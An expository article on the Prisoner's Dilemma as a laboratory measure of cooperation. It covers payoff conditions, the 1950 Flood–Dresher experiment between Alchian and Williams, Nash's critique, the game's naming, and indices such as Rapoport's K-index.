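# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a Laboratory Measure of Cooperation, from the Flood–Dresher Payoff Matrix to Cross-Population Studies

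## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what does a cooperation rate record?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both act selfishly than if neither does. Each player chooses to "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player gets. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, ran an experiment with a version of it in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The name came later, from a story about a prosecutor who separately tempts two prisoners to confess. A Google Scholar search for the name returned 62,000 results in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025).

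The game appeals to experimenters partly because it lets them measure cooperation, a vague term, by counting choices. A participant chooses either to cooperate or to defect. The cooperation rate is the percentage of choices in a session that were cooperative, say 38 percent. Interpreting that rate properly requires understanding the payoffs first.

### Reading the payoff matrix

Suppose the players are Anna and Ben and the payoffs are in dollars. Anna's move selects a row of the table and Ben's move selects a column. Each cell lists Anna's earnings first, then Ben's.

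| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Anna cooperates and Ben defects, she gets nothing and he gets $5. The game is symmetric, meaning that both players face the same four payoffs, each labelled with a letter. A player who defects alone gets T (the "temptation", here 5), and one who cooperates alone gets S (the "sucker's payoff", 0). Each player gets R (the "reward", 3) if both cooperate and P (the "punishment", 1) if both defect. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call these values "conventional" in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them for the computer tournament he organised in 1979.

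If Ben cooperates, Anna earns $3 by cooperating and $5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she earns $0 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defecting earns her more whatever Ben does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating.

Defecting still earns Anna more on average if she is unsure what Ben will do. Suppose she thinks he will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns her an average of 3q dollars, and defecting earns her 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The difference is 1 + q dollars, which is never less than a dollar and, with these payoffs, grows as she becomes more confident that Ben will cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Anna only has to know her own payoffs to reach this conclusion. She doesn't need to know Ben's or believe that he is rational.

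Ben can reason in the same way, so two players who want only money will both defect. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. If both cooperate, either player can gain $2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can gain $1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone loses $1. Yet Anna and Ben would both prefer the $3 each would get from mutual cooperation to the $1 each gets from mutual defection.

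The payoffs in the table are amounts of money, which the experimenter controls. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe their payoffs as material and make no claim about how these relate to what participants value more broadly. If Anna would feel bad about taking $5 while Ben gets nothing, the table gives her earnings correctly but not her preferences, which the experimenter doesn't control.

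### Two conditions, and games that miss them

Experimenters often require the four payoffs to meet two conditions, following a 1965 book by the psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah. One is the ordering T > R > P > S. Defecting earns more than cooperating against a cooperator because T exceeds R, and against a defector because P exceeds S. R must exceed P so that both players do worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation.

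The other condition is 2R > T + S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain it as a guard against alternation. If Anna and Ben play many rounds and take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates, each collects T + S over two rounds. With the table above that is $5, compared with $6 for two rounds of steady cooperation. If T were 6 instead of 5, the two arrangements would pay the same, and if T were 7, taking turns would pay more, $7 to $6. A pair that settled on taking turns would then be working together about as well as the game allows, but their recorded cooperation rate would be 50 percent.

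The condition also matters in a single round, though less obviously. Suppose T is 7, and Anna and Ben each roll a die in private and defect only on a six. Each then earns about $3.08 on average, slightly more than the $3 they would each get if both cooperated for certain, so certain cooperation is no longer best for the pair.

Many published experiments use games of this sort. Gächter and colleagues re-examined a data set that the economist Friederike Mengel published in 2018, with 73 games that people had played either once or with randomly changing partners. Of these, 66 satisfy T > R > P > S, and only 36 satisfy both conditions. So in about half of the collection, mutual cooperation earns the pair no more than when one player defects and the other cooperates. Averaging cooperation rates across all the games therefore combines choices that differ in what they do for the other player and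 for the pair.

Some games that fail the ordering have tied payoffs, and certain ties make the game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma. Take T = 5 and R = 3 as before, but set both P and S to 0. Anna still gains $2 by defecting against a cooperator, but she gets nothing either way against a defector. Defecting is now only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. This matters for measurement because someone who expects the other player to defect can cooperate without losing money. An equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player can gain by switching. When P equals S, one player cooperating while the other defects is an equilibrium, because the cooperator would gain nothing by switching and the defector would lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore mistaken in stating that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a tie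 between T and R makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Two games in Mengel's collection set S above P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and there is no longer a dilemma.

In an asymmetric version, such as Flood and Dresher's original game, the players have different payoffs. Anna's might be $5, $3, $1 and $0, while Ben's are $12, $4, $3 and $1. As long as each player's own four payoffs are in the right order, defecting dominates for both, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This argument never compares her payoffs with his, so it doesn't matter whether a dollar means as much to Ben as to Anna. An experimenter using such a game does better to report a separate cooperation rate for each role, because Ben gives up $8 by cooperating with a cooperator and Anna gives up only $2.

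### Playing once, playing ten times, playing until the die says stop

The same payoff table can describe quite different games, depending on whether the players will meet again. In a one-shot game, they play only once. Anna cannot later reward Ben for cooperating or punish him for defecting, so the dominance argument applies unchanged.

In a finitely repeated game, the same two people play a known number of rounds. Reasoning known as backward induction implies that both will defect in every round, despite the prospect of retaliation. In the last round of a ten-round game, no future remains to protect, so both players defect as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and nothing they do there will change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. The argument is valid, but it requires much stronger assumptions than dominance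 does. Each player has to be confident that the other is rational, that the other has the same confidence, and that a partner who has cooperated eight times in a row will still defect next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the literature that attacks these assumptions, and notes that people in long games of fixed length do not in practice behave as the argument prescribes until the last few rounds.

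An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. After every round a chance device decides whether there will be another, and the players know the odds, which experimenters call the continuation probability. If it is 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average, because the expected length is 1/(1 − continuation probability). Backward induction has no known final round to start from, so cooperating can be the best choice even for a player who cares only about money. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this procedure in 1978. If experimenters instead simply hide the number of rounds, each participant guesses privately at the length of the game, and the experimenter does not know what they guessed. Many economists call games with a continuation probability "infinitely repeated", after the theory they use to analyse them, although the games played in the laboratory are finite.

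One-shot play requires many participants, because each person makes one choice and so yields one data point. In the one-shot experiments of *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, each participant made a single decision and got no feedback, and the last two experiments used 603 people each. Experimenters can use fewer people by having them play many rounds and change partners each time. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), the experimenters randomly assigned participants to new groups in every round to reproduce one-shot conditions, and excluded anyone who had taken part in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment before. But participants still remember earlier rounds, so someone whom three strangers have just exploited may not treat a fourth as he would have treated the first.

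### From a session to a percentage

The sessions in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) were typical of experimental economics. He recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, through university web pages and signs on campus. They sat at computer terminals and never learned whom they were playing. One side chose between U and D and the other between L and R, and the words cooperation and defection did not appear in the instructions. In one of his two matrices the payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10 points, and 200 points bought a dollar, so defecting against a cooperator earned an extra 17.5 cents a round. Participants played an unpaid practice match under each set of rules and then up to ten paid ones. No two people met in more than one match, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that one person's choices could not indirectly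 affect a later partner through other players. In half of the sessions a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the match continued. After about an hour the students collected their earnings privately in cash, $18.94 on average, including $5 for turning up.

Online sessions are shorter and cheaper. Gächter and colleagues recruited 1,609 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play one game each. The moves were labelled A and B, and which letter meant cooperation was random. Participants had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing. The session took about 15 minutes and paid $3.13 on average. When participants make many decisions, experimenters often pay for only one of them, drawn at random. In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, each participant played 192 one-shot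 games and was paid for one of them.

The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative choices divided by the total number of choices, but the experimenter has to decide which choices to count. In the one-shot games of Dal Bó's die-rolling sessions, 26 percent of participants cooperated in the first match and 5 percent in the last. His main figure for these games is 9 percent, which excludes the first three matches because he treated them as a period of learning. Any of the three figures could fairly be reported as the students' cooperation rate. Repeated games give the experimenter even more options. Dal Bó and Fréchette mostly report only the first round, since later choices depend on what the partner has already done and random stopping makes some games longer than others.

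A cooperation rate is the share of individual choices that are cooperative, not the share of pairs in which both players cooperate. When 9 percent of choices are cooperative, two strangers will both cooperate by chance less than 1 percent of the time, and Dal Bó found mutual cooperation in just over 1 percent of his one-shot games. With a continuation probability of 3/4, the cooperation rate was about 38 percent. By chance, both partners would have cooperated in about 14 percent of rounds, but they did so in around 24 percent because partners who could respond to each other had begun to match each other's moves.

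A cooperation rate is a share of choices, so it doesn't show how many people are cooperators. Gächter and colleagues also had 162 students at the University of Nottingham play eight one-shot games with different payoffs, without telling them any results until the end. The students cooperated in 2.96 of the eight games on average, a rate of 37 percent. Of the students, 8 percent cooperated every time, 25 percent never did, and the other 67 percent cooperated in some games but not others.

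Cooperation rates varied widely across those eight games and the groups that played them. The Nottingham students cooperated 49 percent of the time when the payoffs were T = 600, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90, but 28 percent of the time in a harsher game with payoffs of 800, 500, 400 and 40. Mechanical Turk workers who played the same eight games cooperated 42 percent of the time in the harsher one, while other Mechanical Turk workers who played only that game cooperated 53 percent of the time. Either 28 percent or 53 percent would be accurate on its own, but a reader could not tell how much of the figure came from the people and how much from the game.

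## What did Flood and Dresher test in 1950, and how did their game get its name?

Flood and Dresher ran their experiment in January 1950 to test a theory. Other researchers later used the game to study how cooperative people are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out game theory in a 1944 book, and in the same month as the experiment, the mathematician John Nash published a two-page paper on what economists now call the Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach such an equilibrium in games where players cannot make binding agreements and one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

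Flood and Dresher chose a game in which equilibrium play pays badly. If it paid well, the game would be a poor test, because people might arrive at the equilibrium simply by looking for money. Roth (1993) explains in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that Flood and Dresher expected the game to be a hard test for the theory, and they were right.

### The matrix in pennies

The players in the original game were called Row and Column, and their moves had numbers. The payoffs are in pennies, with Row's listed first, and negative numbers are losses.

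| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

If Column plays 1, Row loses a penny by playing 1 and breaks even by playing 2. If Column plays 2, Row earns half a penny by playing 1 and a penny by playing 2. Row does better with move 2 in both cases, so move 2 is Row's defection and move 1 is cooperation.

Column, unlike Row, always does better by playing 1. If Row plays 1, Column earns 2 pennies by playing 1 and 1 penny by playing 2. If Row plays 2, Column earns half a penny by playing 1 and loses a penny by playing 2. Column therefore defects with move 1 and cooperates with move 2. Mutual cooperation is the top right cell of the table, and mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the bottom left.

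In the letters introduced earlier, Row's payoffs are T = 1, R = ½, P = 0 and S = −1, and Column's are T = 2, R = 1, P = ½ and S = −1. Both sets have the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, and 2R is larger than T + S for each player, so neither would earn more by taking turns defecting than by mutual cooperation. But the game favors Column, who earns twice as much as Row when both cooperate and still earns half a penny when both defect, while Row gets nothing. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each player the same extra half penny, which matters later.

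### A hundred rounds between colleagues

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, played Row, and John Williams of RAND played Column. They repeated the game for 100 rounds, and each man earned the sum of his payoffs. They could not talk, and each learned only which move the other had chosen.

Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, and both defected in 14 rounds, according to *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)*, an encyclopedia entry on the game. Alchian therefore defected 32 times, 18 of them alone, and Williams defected 22 times, 8 of them alone. That leaves 60 rounds in which both cooperated. Multiplying these counts by the payoffs gives each man's earnings in pennies.

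| Outcome | Rounds | Alchian | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Alchian cooperates | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Only Williams cooperates | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Both defect | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **65** |

The totals agree with the $0.40 and $0.65 that Roth reports. If both men had defected throughout, as the equilibrium requires, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams $0.50. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned $0.50 and Williams $1.00. Together they earned $1.05, compared with $0.50 at equilibrium and $1.50 under full cooperation, so they obtained 55 percent of the possible gain from cooperating.

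The two men cooperated in 146 of their 200 choices, a rate of 73 percent by the measure that later experimenters adopted. Their choices were also correlated. If each had cooperated independently at his own rate, both would have cooperated in about 53 rounds and both would have defected in about 7. Instead, both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

The comments each player wrote during the game help explain the pattern. William Poundstone's 1992 book on the game reproduces them, as Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) points out. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a short account for students, Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect. Williams immediately saw the value of cooperating and started to do so, and Alchian joined him after about ten rounds. But Alchian still defected occasionally because he was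 unhappy that Williams was earning more, and Williams would defect in the next round to punish him. Williams wrote "The stinker" after one of these defections, and elsewhere called Alchian "a shady character" and complained that he "can't stand success."

Alchian saw the same rounds differently. In a passage quoted in *Fairness vs Goodness*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that Williams "won't share" and would punish him for trying. The essay interprets the whole game as a dispute about fairness, in which Williams wanted both of them to cooperate every time to maximize their combined total, while Alchian wanted them to earn about the same.

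Alchian could have got what he wanted if both men had cooperated for four rounds and he alone had defected in every fifth. Williams gains half a penny more than Alchian in each round of mutual cooperation, so he would be two pennies ahead after four. When Alchian alone defects, he gains a penny and Williams loses one, which would close that gap and leave each man with three pennies. Over 100 rounds, each would make 60 cents. That is 10 cents more for Alchian than full cooperation and 40 cents less for Williams, though still 10 cents more than Williams would get in equilibrium.

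Alchian's 18 lone defections are close to the 20 that this plan calls for. But Williams never accepted the arrangement, and the punishments cost both players money. Alchian finished 10 cents and Williams 35 cents below what full cooperation would have paid them, which narrowed the gap between their winnings from 50 cents to 25.

This complicates using the cooperation rate as a measure of goodwill. If the two men had settled on the five-round pattern, Alchian's rate would have been 80 percent and Williams's 100 percent, even though both were keeping the same bargain. An observer who saw only the percentages would have called Alchian less cooperative.

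The quarrel eventually died down. Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, and Alchian defected in round 99. According to the Stanford University page, both men defected in the last round, but according to a reader commenting on the LessWrong essay, Williams cooperated to the end.

### Splitting the difference, or one long game?

Flood described the experiment in a 1952 RAND report and then in a journal paper, *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958). The paper covers six experiments on games and bargaining. It also proposes adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the existing theory, which did not specify exactly how much one person should pay another in an ordinary deal such as the sale of a used car. If the seller would take any price above $400 and the buyer would pay up to $500, splitting the difference gives a price of $450.

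According to Roth, Flood and Dresher thought the game between Alchian and Williams was evidence against the hypothesis that players tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a cooperative principle of splitting the difference would better explain the results of such games.

The results are weaker evidence for the split-the-difference principle than against the equilibrium. One way to split the difference would be to share equally whatever the pair gains over the equilibrium. Full cooperation does this, since it gives each man 50 cents more than he would get if both always defected. But Alchian took 40 cents of the 55 cents they gained, and Williams took 15. Another way would be to equalise total earnings, which they also did not do. The result lies between the two, as one might expect from players who disagreed about how to split the difference.

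Nash raised a more basic objection after reading a draft of the 1952 report, and Flood printed his comments in a footnote. Nash wrote that the experiment was flawed as a test of equilibrium theory because the two men were really playing "one large multimove game". In a zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, an experimenter can reasonably treat a series of rounds as separate games. Here the players could reward and punish each other, and they plainly did. A strategy for the large game is a complete plan for all 100 rounds, including how to react to anything the other player might do.

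Nash agreed that in a game of exactly 100 rounds, the only true equilibrium is for both players to defect every time, by the backward induction described in the previous section. But he pointed out that the players come very close to an equilibrium if each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Game theorists now call this strategy "grim", or the grim trigger.

The plan is close to an equilibrium because neither player can raise his earnings by more than 1 percent by breaking it. If both men follow it, Alchian makes 50 cents and Williams a dollar. If Alchian defected in round 50, he would earn a penny instead of half a penny in that round but nothing in the remaining 50, and he would finish with 25.5 cents. He does best by waiting to defect until round 100, when Williams can't retaliate, and this gains him half a penny. Williams can gain one penny in the same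 way. A player who isn't calculating very finely therefore has almost no reason to depart from the plan. Nash noted that the plan can be an exact equilibrium if the players don't know which round will be the last.

Nash also doubted that anyone could properly reason backwards through 100 rounds. He expected real players to behave roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and perhaps a few earlier defections to test the opponent. But he was surprised by how much money the two men had failed to collect, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

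Flood and Dresher thanked Nash for the comments, printed them, and said that they would not change their interpretation.

Both sides were partly right. Nash conceded that the exact equilibrium of the long game was permanent defection, and Alchian and Williams played nothing like it, so Flood and Dresher could fairly say that the prediction had failed. But their experiment did not test a single round between strangers, where defecting is dominant. Nash's alternative describes the last 18 rounds rather well, but not the earlier play. A player following the grim plan would have stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal, whereas Alchian and Williams repeatedly returned to cooperating after defections.

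The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, found that the footnote's ten sentences contain a remarkable number of ideas that later became important in game theory. These include the distinction between games with a known and an unknown end, approximate equilibrium, and the use of people's limited reasoning ability to explain their behavior.

Nash also suggested an experiment in which players rotated among several opponents and learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end. He wrote that the results would have been "quite different". The Nottingham students described in the previous section played under conditions close to these and cooperated about half as often as Alchian and Williams. The students also faced different payoffs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

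### What one pair cannot show

All two hundred choices came from the same two people reacting to each other. When Williams defected to punish Alchian, for example, he was responding to Alchian's choice. The experiment therefore provides only one observation of how people in general play this game, and it gives no indication of how much a second pair would have differed from the first.

One pair's play could still refute a theory that all intelligent players always choose the equilibrium. But Roth phrases the hypothesis that Flood and Dresher rejected as a claim about what players *tend* to do, and testing that requires more pairs. He calls the experiment "very exploratory" and notes that its authors said as much in the opening paragraph of the published version. Confidence in the finding comes from the many later experiments that, according to Roth, also found earnings well away from the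 equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

Williams and Alchian were also not typical players. *The Game*, a web page about the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the games he played, describes how Williams pushed for a mathematics division at RAND and hired many people who became famous in mathematics and economics, including Shapley. Williams and Alchian knew who they were playing, and they were likely to meet again after the experiment. A player who exploited his colleague for a few pennies might have to face complaints later, which the payoff matrix did not account for.

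The design also makes it impossible to say why Williams cooperated more often than Alchian, even though cooperating cost him more. Against a cooperator, Williams gave up a penny by cooperating and Alchian gave up half a penny. Against a defector, Williams gave up a penny and a half and Alchian a penny. Perhaps Williams was more patient, or understood the game sooner, or perhaps anyone in the better-paid role would have been content to leave things as they were. If the men had swapped roles for another 100 rounds, the experiment might have begun to separate these explanations.

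Some of the people involved soon drew lessons for experimental design. At a 1952 conference of game theorists and experimenters in Santa Monica, Nash, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering presented a study of bargaining games with several players. In their closing advice, quoted by Roth, they said experimenters should not keep the same players together, because players then treat a series of games as a single, more complicated game. They also recommended unsymmetrical games, in which no division is obviously fair.

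The second recommendation came from watching players in symmetrical games, who often agreed on equal shares. In Roth's view, Nash and his colleagues seem to have worried that a concern for fairness might overwhelm the motives the experimenter was trying to create with money. The game between Alchian and Williams suggests that players still care about fairness in asymmetric games, since the two men had no obvious fair solution and spent much of the game fighting over what one would be. Later experimenters with the Prisoner's Dilemma often followed the advice about changing partners, but most of them used symmetric games.

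### From Dresher's blackboard to the police station

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who was supervising Nash's doctorate, added the story of the two prisoners a few months after the experiment. He came across the game on Dresher's blackboard, according to an account by Philip Straffin that Roth cites. Tucker made up the story to explain the game to psychologists in a talk at Stanford University in May 1950.

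*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints the story from Tucker's one-page handout. The police are holding two men separately on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

Staying silent is cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing is defecting. The payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2 for both men. Tucker kept the structure of the game on the blackboard but made it symmetric, so neither prisoner has Alchian's reason to feel unfairly treated.

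Tucker called his handout "A Two-Person Dilemma", and the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" appears nowhere in it. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García trace the first published account under that name to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In this version, a district attorney is sure that two suspects are guilty but can't prove it. If both stay silent, he will convict them of something minor, such as petty larceny or illegal possession of a weapon. If both confess, he will recommend less than the maximum sentence. If only one confesses, that suspect gets off lightly and the other gets the full penalty. Luce and Raiffa also expressed the outcomes as years in prison.

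They described the story as popular and "known as the prisoner's dilemma", so people must have been using the name before 1957. It is unclear who came up with it. Tucker may have used it in conversation or even in the talk, but his handout gives no evidence that he did.

Many accounts, including *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)* and Poundstone's book, state more definitely that Tucker named the game in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy used to say the same, and its current version suggests how the mistake may have arisen. A journal reprinted Tucker's handout in 1983 as "A Two-Person Dilemma: The Prisoner's Dilemma", but the subtitle was not on the sheet he gave to his audience.

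Others have also been credited with the story. Another Encyclopedia.com entry, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes it to Harold Kuhn, a different Princeton mathematician. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested that Tucker's lecture was really about the work of his student Nash. This has some basis, since Nash's 1950 dissertation contains a game with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the game is the second of six examples illustrating his technical ideas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he drew no special attention to it or to the feature that later made it famous. The blackboard account suggests that Tucker got the game from Dresher.

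The economist Eric Rasmusen ran into the confusion in the 1980s while checking references for a textbook. He asked Shapley, who sent him to Tucker, who sent him to Straffin's article. In *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, Rasmusen (2000) asks whether credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma should go to Dresher and Flood, who produced the payoff matrix, or to Tucker, who produced the story, and he leaves the question open. Experimenters need the matrix but can omit the story, as Dal Bó did with his students. But the story gave the table of half-penny payoffs a memorable name, and Tucker wrote it for psychologists, many of whose colleagues later ran experiments with the game.

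### Raiffa's unpublished experiments

Raiffa had come across the game himself before he co-wrote the book that put its name into print. Around 1950 he was a graduate student at the University of Michigan, working ten hours a week on a research project for the United States Navy. There was little theory then about games in which both players can gain, so he went through the various kinds of games with two players and two moves each. One struck him as paradoxical because, as he told Fienberg (2008) in *The Early Statistical Years*, "two wise players do worse than two dumb players".

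Raiffa analysed a version of the game that lasts a fixed number of rounds, say 20. He knew that defecting throughout is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, but not to every opponent, and he doubted that his own opponents would defect throughout. So he assigned probabilities to the ways other people might play and worked out what he should do given those beliefs.

Anna and Ben's game from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why this matters. Suppose they play 20 rounds, and Anna is sure that Ben will cooperate through round 17 unless she defects first, in which case he will defect from then on. If she defects from the start, she makes $5 once and $1 in each of the other 19 rounds, or $24. If she cooperates for 16 rounds and then defects, she makes $48 in the first 16 rounds, $5 in round 17 and $3 over the last three, or $56. Waiting one round longer would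 give her $54. Her best plan is to cooperate for most of the game and stop just before Ben does. In practice she can't be sure when he will stop, which is why Raiffa used probabilities.

Raiffa also ran the game in the laboratory. He told Fienberg that most analytically minded players start by cooperating and turn hostile towards the end, and that it is hard to predict when they will switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he tested both "tutored" and "untutored" players, and that neither group played as backward induction prescribes. Raiffa found this independently, and it is the same general pattern that Alchian and Williams produced. He apparently mentioned the finding in a report to the Navy, which the encyclopedia dates to 1951 and Raiffa himself to 1950, but the more accessible versions of the report leave it out. There is no published cooperation rate to compare with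 the 73 percent from RAND.

Raiffa never claimed to have discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma. He told Fienberg that probably hundreds of other people he didn't know about had investigated games of this kind. He also thought economists had probably known long before 1950 that players can each follow a dominant strategy and both end up worse off. On this view, the 1950 work was new because it isolated the problem in a small, precise game that two people could play.

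### How the game became symmetric, and changed its purpose

None of these people hurried to publicise the game, but interest in it grew. Researchers published more than a thousand articles on it in the 1960s and 1970s, according to one count quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Flood's 1952 report led to follow-up experiments by the psychologist Alvin Scodel and his colleagues, who also paid participants in money. Some of their observations made them wonder whether such small payments differed from imaginary ones.

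The purpose of the experiments was also changing. In the 1950 RAND experiment, the amount of cooperation had been evidence for or against an equilibrium, but by 1960 researchers were arguing about the amount itself. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, took up Luce and Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people will cooperate if they play the game repeatedly. Other researchers had reported low levels of cooperation and concluded that the conjecture had no support. Lave, also writing for RAND, presented techniques that produced higher levels and attributed the disagreement to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

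By 1965 some psychologists described the game as a way of observing attitudes. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues wrote that players could show trust by cooperating or suspicion by defecting. Flood and Dresher's experiment had not relied on this interpretation, because they needed to know only whether the players chose the equilibrium moves, not why. The players' reasons matter, however, once a researcher treats cooperation as a sign of trust. Alchian's occasional defections, for instance, had more to do with his view of a fair share than with any suspicion of Williams.

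A symmetric game is more convenient for this new purpose because an experimenter can pool both players' choices into one cooperation rate. Symmetry also removes the grievance caused by unequal payoffs, but it makes an equal split the obvious goal, which Nash and his colleagues had warned about. Tucker's version was already symmetric, and Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 book helped standardize the notation that experimenters still use.

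A family of games with no official set of numbers replaced Dresher's matrix. EconPort, a website about economics experiments, defines the symmetric game by the two conditions given in the previous section, though the second applies only to repeated play. Any four numbers that satisfy them will do. Even writers who present a particular table as the core of the dilemma choose different numbers. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong essay, gives 2 for mutual defection, while Axelrod's tournament gave 1.

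| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and Dresher, Row (pennies) | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| Flood and Dresher, Column (pennies) | 2 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Tucker's handout (units of reward or fine) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Axelrod's tournament (points) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Dal Bó, one of two matrices (points) | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 |

Some differences between such tables are superficial. Adding 2 to each of Tucker's payoffs gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 but leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Neither adding a constant nor changing the currency can turn Tucker's game into Axelrod's. In Tucker's game, a player who cooperates with a defector loses as much as each player gains when both switch from defection to cooperation. In Axelrod's game the loss is half as large as that gain, and for Williams in 1950 it was three times as large. Someone willing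 to risk cooperating in one of these games could sensibly refuse in another, even though all are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

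## How much do the numbers in the matrix change the cooperation rate?

The exact numbers in the matrix would make no difference to a one-shot game if players cared only about their own earnings, because defecting would always pay better. But many people cooperate, so the size of the gaps between payoffs may influence them. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah investigated this in the experiments behind their 1965 book. Pairs of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for a few hundred rounds, and the payoffs differed from one symmetric game to another.

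Keiffer and Deutsch's *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* reports a 1964 summary by Rapoport, Chammah and Orwant. People cooperated more often when R was higher and less often when T or P was higher; the summary does not cover S. One would expect all three results if money influences people's choices but does not fully determine them.

Rapoport and Chammah also asked why people defect. A player might do it out of greed, hoping to get T instead of R, or out of fear of getting S instead of P. They concluded that fear mattered more, according to Stan Kaplowitz, who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Daily* in 1970. Their main evidence was how often players cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. Pairs often got stuck in long runs of mutual defection, and fear of being the only one to cooperate seemed to keep them there more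 than hope of being the only one to defect.

In another condition, the experimenters hid the matrix and, after each round, told players only what they had earned. Rapoport and Chammah expected cooperation to rise, since players would be less aware that defecting dominates, but it fell. Kaplowitz takes this as further evidence of fear, though the evidence is rather weak because hiding the matrix hides S as well as T. The result does suggest that people don't defect only because they can see that it pays.

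These experiments can't isolate the effect of the payoffs. Partners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.9, so a payoff that made one player slightly more likely to defect could also lead the other to cooperate less. As Gächter and colleagues point out, the incentive to defect also differs between the first round and the last, even though the matrix is the same. Most of this section covers one-shot games, which avoid both problems.

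### Describing a matrix with fewer numbers

Any Prisoner's Dilemma has three gaps between neighbouring payoffs. T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. P − S is what a player loses by cooperating against a defector. The three gaps add up to the full range, T − S.

Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed what researchers now call the K-index, which is R − P divided by the range, T − S. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher K should mean more cooperation. Dividing T − R by the range gives an index of greed, and dividing P − S by it gives an index of fear. Greed, fear and K always add up to 1.

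Economists often rescale the whole matrix. They subtract P from every payoff and then divide by R − P, so that mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. In the notation of *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021), a lone defector then gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l. The normalised gain g is (T − R)/(R − P), and the normalised loss l is (P − S)/(R − P). K equals 1/(1 + g + l).

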